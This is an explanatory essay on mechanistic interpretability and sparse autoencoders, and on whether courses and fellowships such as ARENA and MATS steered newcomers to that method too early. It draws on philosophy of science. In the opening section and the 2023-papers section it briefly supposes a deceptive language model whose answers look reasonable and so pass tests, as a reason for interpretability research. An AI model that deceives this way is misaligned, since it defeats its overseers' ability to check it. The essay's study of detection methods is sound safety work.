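# Training programs and the 2023–2025 influx of newcomers into mechanistic interpretability

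## Mechanistic interpretability and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. Developers don't write a network's behavior by hand but design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings (the weights). The finished system can translate or write code, but its developers don't know which steps lead it to a given answer. Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the computation between input and output, which most testing of language models, the networks behind chatbots, does not cover.

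In a February 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Neel Nanda compared mechanistic interpretability to working back from a compiled program to its source code. Nanda had worked on the subject at the AI company Anthropic and was about to join DeepMind. His main reason for doing this work was safety. A deceptive model may give answers that look reasonable, so tests of the answers can miss the deception, but anyone who really understood the computation behind an answer would have to notice it.

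*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into taking the network apart, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess. The first step has caused the most trouble because the parts are far from obvious. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to find them.

### Activations, circuits and superposition

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Pythia-70M, a small open language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of 512 numbers per token from one layer to the next. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 5,120 numbers after each layer. Anyone can download the model and print these numbers, but printing them doesn't show what any one of them represents.

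A circuit is a small set of connected network components that together carry out an identifiable task. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the induction circuit as its running example. This circuit consists of two attention heads, which are components that move information from one token's position to another's. Suppose a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the model has just read "Ada" a second time. The earlier head has already recorded at each token's position which token came before it, so the position of "Lovelace" contains the information that it followed "Ada". The later head uses that record to locate "Lovelace" and make it more likely as the next word.

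Neurons, the single entries in a layer's list of activations, are harder to read in this way than attention heads. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Superposition would explain why some neurons respond to a mixture of things. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, and a dimension is one entry in its list of activations. A network with two-entry activations can store three features by using the direction (1, 0) for the first, (0, 1) for the second and (0.6, 0.8) for the third. When only the third feature is present, at strength 2, the activation is (1.2, 1.6). Both entries are large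 although the first two features are absent, so a researcher who inspects the entries one at a time will see two neurons that each respond to more than one feature. The overlap does little harm as long as the features are rare and seldom occur together.

In 2022 Anthropic researchers trained tiny networks on artificial data with known features and found this kind of packing. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) traces the development of sparse autoencoders to that experiment. For full-sized language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can mix meanings even when a network has room to keep them apart, and that methods meant to undo superposition can find tidy features even when there is no superposition.

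### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a latent and ideally corresponds to one concept. Many papers use "feature" instead, but Sharkey and colleagues use "latent" for what the SAE has learned because "feature" already has several other meanings.

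The language model itself stays unchanged. Researchers run it over a large body of text, save the activations from one layer, and train the SAE on those. For each saved activation x, an encoder computes a list f with one number per latent:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a table of weights and b_enc a list of offsets, and training sets both. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so every latent is either off or positive. The list f is usually much longer than x. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from it:

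x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Each column is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the decoder adds these directions up in proportion to how active their latents are. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over the saved activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ, a number the researcher picks, times the sum of the latents' activations. If λ is zero, the loss does not penalize active latents. If λ is very large, nearly all the latents switch off and the reconstruction is poor.

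The two-entry network above shows what the penalty does. Let the dictionary directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), let b_dec be zero, and let the activation be (1.2, 1.6). The latents (1.2, 1.6, 0) rebuild it exactly, since 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6). The latents (0, 0, 2) also rebuild it exactly, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) gives the same point. The reconstruction error is zero both times, but the penalty is 2.8λ for the first solution and 2λ for the second, so training favors the second, which uses one latent instead of two.

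All three directions have length 1. If the third direction could grow to (6, 8), a latent of only 0.2 would rebuild the activation at a penalty of 0.2λ, so the SAE could lower its loss without becoming sparser. Researchers usually fix the length of the directions to prevent this.

The penalty also makes active latents slightly too small, an effect known as shrinkage. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the third latent is 1.9 rather than 2, because the reconstruction error rises by 0.01 while the penalty falls by 0.02. Later designs avoid shrinkage, for instance by keeping the k most active latents and setting the rest to zero. By late 2026, the version with the plain penalty served mainly as a baseline, according to Barez and colleagues.

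A deeper problem is that the sparsest description may not be the right one. Suppose the activation (1.2, 1.6) arose because the first two features were both present. Using the single latent would still incur a smaller sparsity penalty, so the SAE would represent the activation as a third concept that wasn't there. Sparsity is a proxy for understandability, and Sharkey and colleagues list several ways in which optimizing hard for sparsity can fail to produce understandable latents.

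### How a linear probe differs

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled activations to detect one chosen property. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects requests labeled harmful or harmless, records the model's activation x on each, and fits weights w and an offset b so that w·x + b is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. If harmful requests lay along the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the two-entry network, the fit might give w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1.5. The probe would then classify the activation (1.2, 1.6) as harmful, with a score of 0.5, and (1, 0) as harmless, with a score of −0.9.

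Linear probes are older than SAEs. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied them to each layer of a network and found that the categories it had learned became steadily easier to separate with depth.

A probe needs labels and looks for one property, whereas an SAE returns a whole dictionary of latents without labels, though researchers must then work out what each latent stands for. Sharkey and colleagues say the probe's main limitation is that it can find only concepts that researchers were already looking for. Probes also detect correlation, so one may identify harmful requests from information that the model never uses in forming its answer. SAEs offered the prospect of finding concepts nobody had thought to label, such as one connected with deceiving the user, which makes them better suited to exploration. Barez and colleagues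 regard probes as the more direct instrument when the concept is known in advance, so a probe suits a test with a specific target and good labels.

### The 2023 papers

Two groups independently published the results that made SAEs popular. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) published the first paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, in September. They trained SAEs mainly on Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M. To score latents without reading thousands by hand, they showed GPT-4 passages on which a latent was active, asked it for a description, and had GPT-3.5 predict from that description how active the latent would be on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

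The latents scored higher on average than the model's own neurons, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods. The lead was large in early layers and close to zero in the last layer. Individual scores were modest, with the first five latents in one dictionary ranging from −0.11 to 0.57. A second experiment used sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, where the model should supply "Bob". The group could switch the model to another name by altering latents, with fewer and smaller edits than one of the two statistical methods required.

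Bricken and colleagues followed in October with a more thorough study of a much simpler model, a single-layer transformer (the design behind nearly all language models). They split its 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The closest matching neuron responded to a mix of non-English languages. One of the group then scored the interpretability of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer could not form a guess about it, and the median latent scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

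Anthropic had also considered building models without superposition, but Bricken and colleagues gave up that approach because training can favor neurons that mix meanings even when there is no superposition. For example, suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and four equally likely kinds of input each call for a different next word. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82, if the neuron responds to one kind of input, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it responds to two, so training favors responding to two. This argument counted against one alternative to SAEs, at least for models trained in the usual way to predict text, but had no bearing on probes.

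Researchers had high hopes for sparse autoencoders. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that a complete list of a model's features could provide a guarantee that the model would not do dangerous things such as deceive people, though they called this an ambitious dream. In *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, which announced the October paper, Anthropic concluded that the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science".

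Both papers reported how much their dictionaries missed. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. The main dictionary in the Anthropic study recovered 79% of what its layer contributed to prediction. The problem persisted at larger scale. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which inserting an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 cut its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

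### Why the work suited newcomers

Newcomers could take part with a laptop and an internet connection. Cunningham and colleagues trained an SAE in under an hour on a single data-center graphics card, using activations that needed no labeling. Their paper was one of the founding ones, and its first author did part of the work with help from MATS, a training fellowship in which newcomers do AI safety research under a mentor.

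Beginners needed little computing power to learn the basics. In the starter guide *Concrete steps to get started in transformer mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda promised simple experiments on small models "within minutes, not hours or days", and estimated that a free online notebook could run models up to the size of GPT-2 Medium (about 300 million weights). Free exercises, such as those from the ARENA bootcamp, and the open-source library TransformerLens spared beginners much of the programming. According to the library's introduction, *Getting Started in Mechanistic Interpretability*, "the bar for entry is low" and problems stayed open mostly because too few people were working on them.

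Some evidence suggested that small models were worth studying. Researchers first found the induction circuit in two-layer models, and Nanda told AXRP that it had since appeared in every transformer examined, up to about 13 billion weights. But that is only one circuit, and Nanda said he was unsure how far such findings would carry over to much more capable systems. Sharkey and colleagues later warned that if the field sticks to toy models and easy tasks, its methods may fail where safety depends on them.

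Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working but found none that satisfied them, so they relied on several rough indicators, including whether the latents seemed to make sense on inspection. A beginner could get that kind of feedback in an afternoon, but it did not show whether an SAE would beat a probe at a practical task such as catching harmful requests.

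Between 2023 and 2025, free courses and mentored fellowships taught mechanistic interpretability, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs), to many of the people entering AI safety research. In 2025, several studies reported that SAEs did no better than simpler methods on practical tasks. Did the programs lead the field to settle on SAEs before the evidence justified it?

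## How a research community can settle on a method too early

Premature convergence occurs when a research community settles on one method before the evidence justifies it, at the expense of alternatives. Agreement on a method can help, because researchers who share nothing make slow progress together. Most researchers should also eventually drop the methods that do worse, but philosophers of science disagree about how soon, and about how many people should work on alternatives in the meantime.

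### The case for a shared method

Kuhn made the classic case for convergence in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). His argument rests on exemplars, which are solved problems that students work through and then use as models for new ones. A physics student first learns Newton's second law as force equals mass times acceleration, but learns to use it from problems about falling bodies and pendulums, where the formula takes a different form in each. With practice, the student comes to see a new situation as similar to one already solved. Kuhn thought scientists learn in this way which questions are worth asking and what an acceptable answer looks like, often without being able to state the rules.

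Researchers who share exemplars also spend less time arguing about fundamentals. According to Kuhn, writers on optics before Newton had no common starting point, so each had to build the subject from its foundations. Once a group agrees on its exemplars, its members can study a narrow range of problems in a depth that nobody would attempt otherwise. Kuhn also defended some stubbornness, because researchers who persist after the first contrary results learn more precisely where a method fails.

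Kuhn also argued that a community prefers problems its exemplars suggest it can solve, and may set aside socially important ones that don't fit those exemplars. In mechanistic interpretability, finding the induction circuit in a small model could serve as an exemplar. Beginners who do this gain useful skills, but they also learn to think of a good result as an account of how some component works. They can finish the exercise without asking whether such an account helps anyone detect harmful requests.

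### Dividing researchers among rival methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a community should divide its members among competing methods. In one example, chemists want to know the structure of a molecule. Any single chemist is more likely to find it with X-ray crystallography than by guessing and building models, so they all choose crystallography. But only model-building would have worked on this molecule, so they never find the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the group would have done better if some of them had tried building models.

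Kitcher's simplest formula for the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance of success with unlimited labor, and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. The first few people add the most. Suppose there are 20 researchers, k is 0.1, p is 0.6 for the better method and 0.3 for the weaker one, and at most one of the two can succeed. The best number of people to put on the better method is then

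n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k = (2 + 0.69) / 0.2 ≈ 13.5

where N is the number of researchers. A split of 13 and 7 gives the community a 59% chance of success, against 52% if all 20 use the better method. With only five researchers, all of them should use the better method. So the right division depends on the size of the community, and a clear majority on one method can be part of it.

Ambition may lead researchers to divide themselves between the methods more effectively. If they all want a prize, and everyone on the winning method is equally likely to get it, a method becomes less attractive as more people join it. In the example, two of the 20 would move to the weaker method, which would raise the community's chance to about 56%.

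This stops working when a method needs a critical mass of researchers. One person who switches to it alone achieves almost nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. A MATS mentor could do the same with a stream, the group of fellows who work under one mentor, but could just as easily add the stream to the most crowded method.

The exact numbers are not very reliable. When Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) relaxed the assumptions of Kitcher's model in simulations, the outcome reversed under some conditions (*Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*). *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* also argues that, in practice, scientists trained in one method can't easily move to another, so training and recruitment matter a lot. If that is right, a program that shapes people's first choice of method has more influence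 than one that advises them later.

### Giving a young method time

A new method often looks bad at first. Lakatos argued in *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) that researchers should treat "budding programmes leniently" because such programmes may take decades to produce successful predictions. He disliked Kuhn's account because it seemed to leave no way to tell progress from decay, and he looked for a standard that would allow patience without excusing everything.

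In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) describes a research program as a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions that they revise when results go wrong. One example is William Prout's 1815 claim that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements contradicted it, and Prout's followers blamed impure samples. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation. Early in the twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford's school found that the mistake was an assumption nobody had questioned, that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. Some of the measured weights were averages over atoms that have different weights but behave alike in chemical reactions.

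Sparse autoencoders fit this description fairly well. The core idea is that a network's activations are sums of a few meaningful directions, while the sparsity penalty and the size of the dictionary belong to the protective belt. Researchers who changed the penalty to avoid shrinkage kept the core idea. Lakatos accepted revisions of this kind, but judged them by whether they went on to predict new facts or only explained away old failures.

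Lakatos also held that "there is no refutation without a better theory", so comparison with rivals is essential. Linear probes are an obvious rival to SAEs for tasks such as detecting harmful requests. If probes did better on such a task, SAEs might still be useful for exploration.

Lakatos's advice to give a young method a fair chance is hard to apply because he set no deadline. It also gives little guidance on how many researchers should work on the method. A few persistent chemists were enough to keep Prout's idea alive, and a young method can get a fair chance without attracting most of a field's newcomers.

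### Losing the better method through bad luck

Suppose a new method succeeds 55% of the time, and everyone knows its rival succeeds 50% of the time. A group tries the new method ten times and drops it if it sees four or fewer successes. The probability of i successes is C(10, i) × 0.55^i × 0.45^(10−i), where C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of ten. Adding this up for i from 0 to 4 gives 0.26, so if everyone follows that group, the community abandons the better method about 26% of the time.

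If five groups each run ten trials and decide separately, the probability that all five drop the method is 0.26⁵, or about 0.1%. The extra data explains only a small part of this improvement. If the groups pooled their 50 trials and made one decision, dropping the method when fewer than half succeeded, they would still drop it about 20% of the time. Separate decisions protect the method because it survives if even one group keeps it.

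The drawback of this protection is that the five groups would disagree about 78% of the time, even though one method is better. And if the new method succeeded only 45% of the time, at least one group would keep using it in about 97% of cases.

Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), studied the same problem with researchers who update their beliefs as results come in. In a small example, four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the two researchers above 50% try it. The new treatment is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, which happens 16% of the time. After all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 46%, so everyone returns to the old treatment. If that researcher had seen only one of the two results, the estimate would have been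 56% and the trials would have continued.

Once every researcher has switched back to the old treatment, the mistake is permanent, because work on the old treatment yields no evidence about the new one.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In a cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbors, while in a complete network everyone sees all the results. The cycle settled on the better method more often, but the complete network reached it much faster. From a second version of the model, in 2010, Zollman concluded more generally that a community does better if its members hold different opinions for a while. Either limited communication or strong initial opinions can preserve this temporary variety, known as transient diversity.

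### How far the result reaches

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations under a wider range of conditions. Zollman had used success rates of 50% and 50.1%, which are very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and to zero at 52.5% and above.

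Larger communities also gained less from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the cycle found it in all of them, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. Limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, the batches of data were small and the methods were nearly equal.

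The 55% example shows why batch size matters. If a single group ran 1,000 trials instead of ten and dropped the method when fewer than half succeeded, it would drop the method less than 0.1% of the time, because a 5-point difference is much easier to detect with 1,000 trials.

Transient diversity helped in all the models Rosenstock and colleagues discussed, but they thought there were better ways to get it than keeping scientists ignorant of each other's results. Some researchers can keep exploring a method that looks worse, or the community can demand more data before abandoning a method. Both can be overdone, and *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that mechanisms for preserving diversity may also delay agreement on a successful theory.

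The historical evidence is weaker than it once seemed. Zollman's main example was the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which researchers supposedly abandoned after a large 1954 study by Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomach. For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. The bacterial theory had already lost nearly all its support, so Palmer's study can't have been the main reason for its decline. Radomski and colleagues doubt that other clear examples will be easy to find.

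### What the model leaves out

Zollman's model has no teachers or newcomers, and its researchers start with random, independent opinions. Training could make those opinions more alike before anyone has seen a result, and it could lead groups to make the same mistakes. The 0.1% figure in the example assumes five independent tests, but five groups that learned from the same exercises and use the same flawed test are closer to one group. If there is a 50% chance that all five rely on the same ten trials, the risk of losing the better method rises from 0.1% to about 13%.

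The model also assumes that everyone can recognize a success, but SAE researchers had no agreed way to do this. The assumption matters because the complaint about SAEs is that too many people adopted a new method that was no better than the old ones, whereas researchers in Zollman's examples wrongly abandon a new method. In the model, adopting a method that is no better always corrects itself, since everyone who uses the method produces evidence of how well it works. In practice, a hundred SAE projects won't correct the mistake if none of them compares SAEs with a simpler method.

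Methods in the model also never improve. In practice, a researcher who works on one SAE may make the next one better, which is why Kitcher counted the workers on each method and Lakatos asked for patience. The model also leaves out the effort of learning a new method and the rewards for publishing on a popular subject, both of which could keep people on a method after they have begun to doubt it.

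### Four tests for the training programs

The criticism that training programs led interpretability researchers to settle on SAEs too early combines four claims, and the evidence could support some but not others. For example, if researchers settled on SAEs too early but would have done so without the programs, the programs are not to blame.

1. Newcomers concentrated their work on one method. What they worked on matters here, whatever they believed about its prospects. The claim fails if participants spread out over SAEs, probes, circuits and other subjects. A majority on SAEs would not be enough to show a problem, since the best split in the example from Kitcher's model was 13 to 7. The share also depends on the group: SAEs could dominate among newcomers to interpretability and still occupy a small part of everyone entering AI safety.

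2. They did so before there was evidence that the method beat baselines, the simpler methods against which researchers compare a new one. Early comparisons in which SAEs did better on a downstream task would count against this. A downstream task is a practical task that one can state without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. Results from 2025 can't show that a choice made in early 2024 was unreasonable at the time. The 2023 interpretability scores gave people a reason to explore SAEs but were not a comparison of this kind.

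3. The programs helped cause the concentration. If researchers who never attended a program turned to SAEs at the same time and to the same extent, a common cause such as Anthropic's 2023 paper becomes more likely. The same goes for a shift that began before the programs taught SAEs, and the ulcer case shows how much a check of the dates can change. Applicants may also have chosen a program because they already wanted to work on SAEs. The most informative comparison would be between similar applicants whom a program accepted and rejected.

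4. Alternatives suffered neglect, or correction came slowly. Steady progress on probes and other methods during the same years would be evidence against neglect. A prompt change of direction after the first unfavorable comparisons would be evidence against slow correction, especially if people from the programs had run those comparisons themselves. Calendar time is a poor guide to speed here, since Prout's followers waited about a century and AI research moves much faster. A better measure is how much work went into SAEs between the first good reasons for doubt and the change of direction.

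## What the tutorials, exercises and problem lists taught

In early 2023 a beginner in mechanistic interpretability could find a list of research problems, a software library and a set of exercises free online. Neel Nanda had written the list and the library, and Callum McDougall was turning much of this material into exercises for ARENA, a bootcamp in London. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular only after September 2023, so the dates of the teaching materials help show whether teachers led researchers toward SAEs or followed the researchers' lead.

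### Nanda's 200 problems

In December 2022 Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts for people who wanted to do research but didn't know where to start. The problems fall into nine categories: toy language models, circuits in real language models, models trained on algorithmic tasks, superposition, training dynamics, techniques and tools, image models, reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the features that language models learn. For each category, Nanda explained why it mattered, gave practical tips and listed problems, marking the most exciting with a star.

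Every problem has a grade from A to D. A beginner with some preparation should be able to finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks, while a B problem takes at least several weeks. A C problem would take an intern two or three months, and a D problem is an ambitious idea that still needs a plan. Nanda called the time estimates very rough.

In one of the algorithmic problems, the reader has to work out how a one-layer transformer adds five-digit numbers, and whether its method resembles the one Nanda found in a model trained on addition modulo 113. There, totals start again from zero at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda's model learned to treat numbers as angles. The number 100 is 100/113 of a full turn, or about 318.6 degrees, and 20 is about 63.7 degrees. They add up to 382.3 degrees, which is one full turn plus 22.3 degrees, the angle for 7.

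Anthropic's researchers predicted from their toy networks that a network gives its most important features their own dimensions. One of the superposition problems is to test this prediction in GPT-2. GPT-2 relies heavily on each token's position in a text, so the test is whether it stores position in dimensions that nothing else uses. Either problem could lead to a good result without any downstream task.

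Nanda said the listed problems were the concrete ones where a newcomer could most easily make progress, and warned that many important problems were less concrete. This is a reasonable way to choose exercises for beginners but a worse way to divide up a field's labor. The list may have served both purposes for many readers, since it ranged from short practice problems to projects that could become serious research.

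Jay Bailey, a reader of the series, put all the problems into a shared spreadsheet that people could sort by difficulty. Anyone working on a problem could leave contact details there to find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. This is a small version of the coordination Kitcher wanted, because it spreads people out over different problems, though only those on the list.

The problem list didn't include SAEs. Nanda pointed this out in a July 2024 note, where he warned that the list was fairly out of date and no longer a reliable source of problems, and named SAEs as one of the more interesting areas by then. The omission isn't surprising, because the list came out about nine months before Cunningham and colleagues published their SAE paper. People who picked a project from the list in 2023 were choosing among circuits, toy models, superposition and its other categories, none of which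 directed them to SAEs.

The problem list may have prepared some readers indirectly for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Readers who took up the superposition problems learned to see overlapping features as a central obstacle, and SAEs emerged in late 2023 as a way around it. The list doesn't show how many people came to SAEs this way.

### TransformerLens and a standard exercise

Ordinary code for running a language model returns scores for the next token. With TransformerLens, Nanda's library, a single command also returns the activations from every layer and the attention pattern of every head. The user can then attach hooks, short functions that run partway through the model's computation, to change any of these numbers and see how the prediction changes.

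The standard first exercise is to find the induction circuit in a two-layer model. The student generates a string of, say, 50 random tokens and gives it to the model twice in a row. The first copy is unpredictable, but a model with an induction circuit can predict the second by looking back at the first. At the tenth token of the second copy, position 60, the correct next token is the one at position 11, 49 places back.

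The student therefore takes each head's attention pattern, a table of how much each position draws on each earlier one, and averages the entries 49 places back. A head that always put all its attention there would score 1. A head at position 60 that spread its attention evenly over everything so far would put only 1/60 of it there, or less than 0.02. If the model has an induction circuit, a few second-layer heads score clearly higher than the rest. The same average taken one place back identifies the earlier head that records which token came before.

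Attention patterns are only clues, since a head can attend to a position without doing anything useful with the information there. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an unofficial companion to the course, next has the student measure how much each head contributes and then read the mechanism from the weights. The student can switch off a head with a hook and check how much worse the model gets at predicting the second copy. The student then multiplies the weight matrices of the two heads to see whether the later head attends to positions containing the information that the earlier one writes.

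A harder exercise covers the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. It uses sentences like the one about Alice's snack in Cunningham and colleagues' experiment, where the model should supply "Bob". Suppose the model scores "Bob" 3 points higher than "Alice", and 3 points lower when Bob gives the snack. The student runs the second version of the sentence but replaces one head's output with that head's output from the first. If the gap (the score for "Bob" minus the score for "Alice") moves from −3 to −1, that head accounts for a third of the difference between the two versions. In path patching, which is more selective, the student changes only what one component passes to another, which helps show how the heads are connected.

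Both exercises teach good habits. Students intervene on the model instead of just looking at it, and they can check their answers against a published circuit. But they always explain a behavior that someone else chose because it has a neat explanation. The exercises also include no rival method, so students don't practice asking whether something simpler would have worked as well.

### How ARENA chose what to teach

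ARENA's course grew out of a bootcamp in which Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, taught machine learning through exercises. McDougall attended the second of these bootcamps, then quit a job to work on AI safety full-time. The first ARENA had five full-time participants. The second ARENA, according to O'Rourke and McDougall's report, ran for six weeks from May to June 2023 and drew on Redwood's bootcamp and a deep learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton. It had five days on the basics, eight on transformers and interpretability, seven on reinforcement learning and four on training large models.

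Much of the interpretability material came from Nanda. At ARENA in 2023, participants built a transformer and used TransformerLens to find induction heads. They could then choose among exercises on the indirect-object circuit, on superposition, and on models trained for toy tasks such as checking whether brackets match. The course did not cover SAEs, and it ended more than two months before Cunningham and colleagues' paper on them.

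O'Rourke and McDougall still thought the course leaned too heavily toward interpretability. The subject had advantages for teaching, such as quick feedback and low computing costs, but they wanted a much better balance and planned to add other kinds of safety research. They also believed that interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because programs like ARENA had produced so much teaching material about it. Their view is valuable evidence that a program's materials drew newcomers to a subject, because it comes from people inside the program, but it concerns interpretability as a whole rather than SAEs.

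Replying to a critic of ARENA, McDougall said that so many participants chose interpretability for their final projects because they had spent a lot of time around researchers doing interesting work on it. This is compatible with the earlier explanation, but only the earlier one is visible in the teaching materials.

In *How ARENA course material gets made* (July 2024), McDougall explained how a paper becomes an exercise. McDougall first finds working code, preferably a published notebook, then reproduces the main results and turns pieces of the code into tasks for students. The indirect-object exercise began as one of Nanda's demonstration notebooks. The superposition exercise began as a notebook from Anthropic, and its final part, on an SAE trained on a language model, came from another of Nanda's notebooks.

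This way of working is efficient, but it lets a few people's choices shape what many newcomers learn. Someone who learned from ARENA, someone who used Nanda's notebooks directly and someone who joined his MATS stream would have seemed to have trained independently, though much of what they knew came from the same source.

McDougall also wanted exercise topics to be active areas of research, and left out causal tracing, an influential technique, partly because it no longer attracted much work. The rule makes sense for a course that prepares people for research jobs. But it also means that a method with many researchers gains exercises, which then bring in more researchers, while a less active method gets neither, even if nobody has found that it works badly.

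### The first SAE exercises

McDougall posted ARENA's first SAE exercises on 29 November 2023, less than two months after Anthropic's October paper. They were part of the course planned for early 2024, but McDougall released them ahead of time after talking to Nanda and others in the interpretability streams at MATS.

This order of events is evidence that ARENA did not start the move to SAEs, since McDougall wrote exercises after researchers had published and the topic was already attracting attention. ARENA could still have made the move bigger. Two months is very fast for a course, and from then on anyone with a web browser could learn to train an SAE from working code.

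The first version of *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)* was mostly about superposition. After an update on 20 December, the exercises came in seven sets, and only the last two covered sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In the first of these, students train an SAE on one of Anthropic's toy networks. They learn to reset any dead latents, which stay switched off during training, and the SAE then recovers every feature. In the second, students explore an SAE trained on a language model. One of its latents responds to an opening bracket in code that uses Django, a web framework, and makes "django" more likely as the next token.

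The toy network is a sensible place to start, because students can compare the features the SAE finds with the true ones. It's also close to the best case for an SAE, since the data consist of a few rare features added together. Nobody has a list of the true features for a language model, so a student who finds the Django latent can't tell how much the SAE has missed. McDougall advised ending each section of an exercise with a satisfying result if possible, such as a plot or some text from a model, and SAEs were very good for producing such results.

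The material grew quickly in 2024. By October, when McDougall revised it, *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* had two sets, one on the theory of superposition and a much larger one focused on SAEs. In the longest part of the larger set, students learn to load SAEs trained by others, rebuild the displays researchers use to inspect latents, and look for the latents involved in particular behaviors, including the indirect-object task. Later parts cover circuits made of latents and the training of new SAEs on several models. The outline includes metrics for judging an SAE during training, but no comparison with a linear probe on a downstream task.

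At the end of 2024 Nanda gave a conference talk, *Sparse Autoencoders*, about what researchers had learned in the past year. Nanda called SAEs a big focus of recent work and promised to assess the evidence for them and their biggest problems. Nanda, whose notes and notebooks had done much to introduce beginners to SAEs, was therefore raising doubts about them in public before most of the unfavorable comparisons of 2025.

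### New advice in 2025

In January 2025 newcomers got a second list of open problems, very different from the first, in a review by Sharkey and colleagues. Its more than two dozen authors, including Nanda, came from companies, universities and nonprofits, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT. The review covers improvements to the methods, ways to apply them to particular goals, and social and political questions about the field.

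Most of the sample problems in Nanda's first list involved studying a model with tools the reader could largely take for granted. The review treated the tools themselves as a large part of the problem and criticized SAEs in detail. Readers in early 2025 would have found SAEs presented as a leading method with serious weaknesses. The review was less useful as a starting point because it didn't grade problems for beginners or estimate how long they would take. Nanda later recommended it as an overview but told beginners not to defer to it too much, because it was largely written by opinionated researchers who each wrote their own sections.

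Nanda's September 2025 guide for newcomers differed a lot from his earlier advice. He now recommended spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before attempting longer work. He listed linear probes and SAEs among the essential techniques, but said beginners only needed to write code that used an SAE and shouldn't worry about training their own. He considered ARENA's SAE exercises worthwhile, but put the introduction to interpretability and the exercises on patching ahead of them.

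In the guide, Nanda also warns about fads, in which a line of research becomes popular for a year or so, makes some progress and runs into its limits. The field then moves on, but newcomers catching up on the literature may not notice. Two of Nanda's examples had been whole categories on the first list: small models trained on algorithmic tasks, which included the work on addition modulo 113, and the search for circuits in language models. Identifying another circuit was no longer enough, because researchers had already shown several times that they could do it.

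The third example was incremental research on SAEs, by which Nanda meant making small refinements to the design, or picking a task and trying SAEs on it to see what happened. Nanda admitted working on such papers and said they had made some sense when it still looked as if SAEs might transform the field. Nanda still recommended SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring a puzzling behavior when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, and thought substantially different designs were also worth trying.

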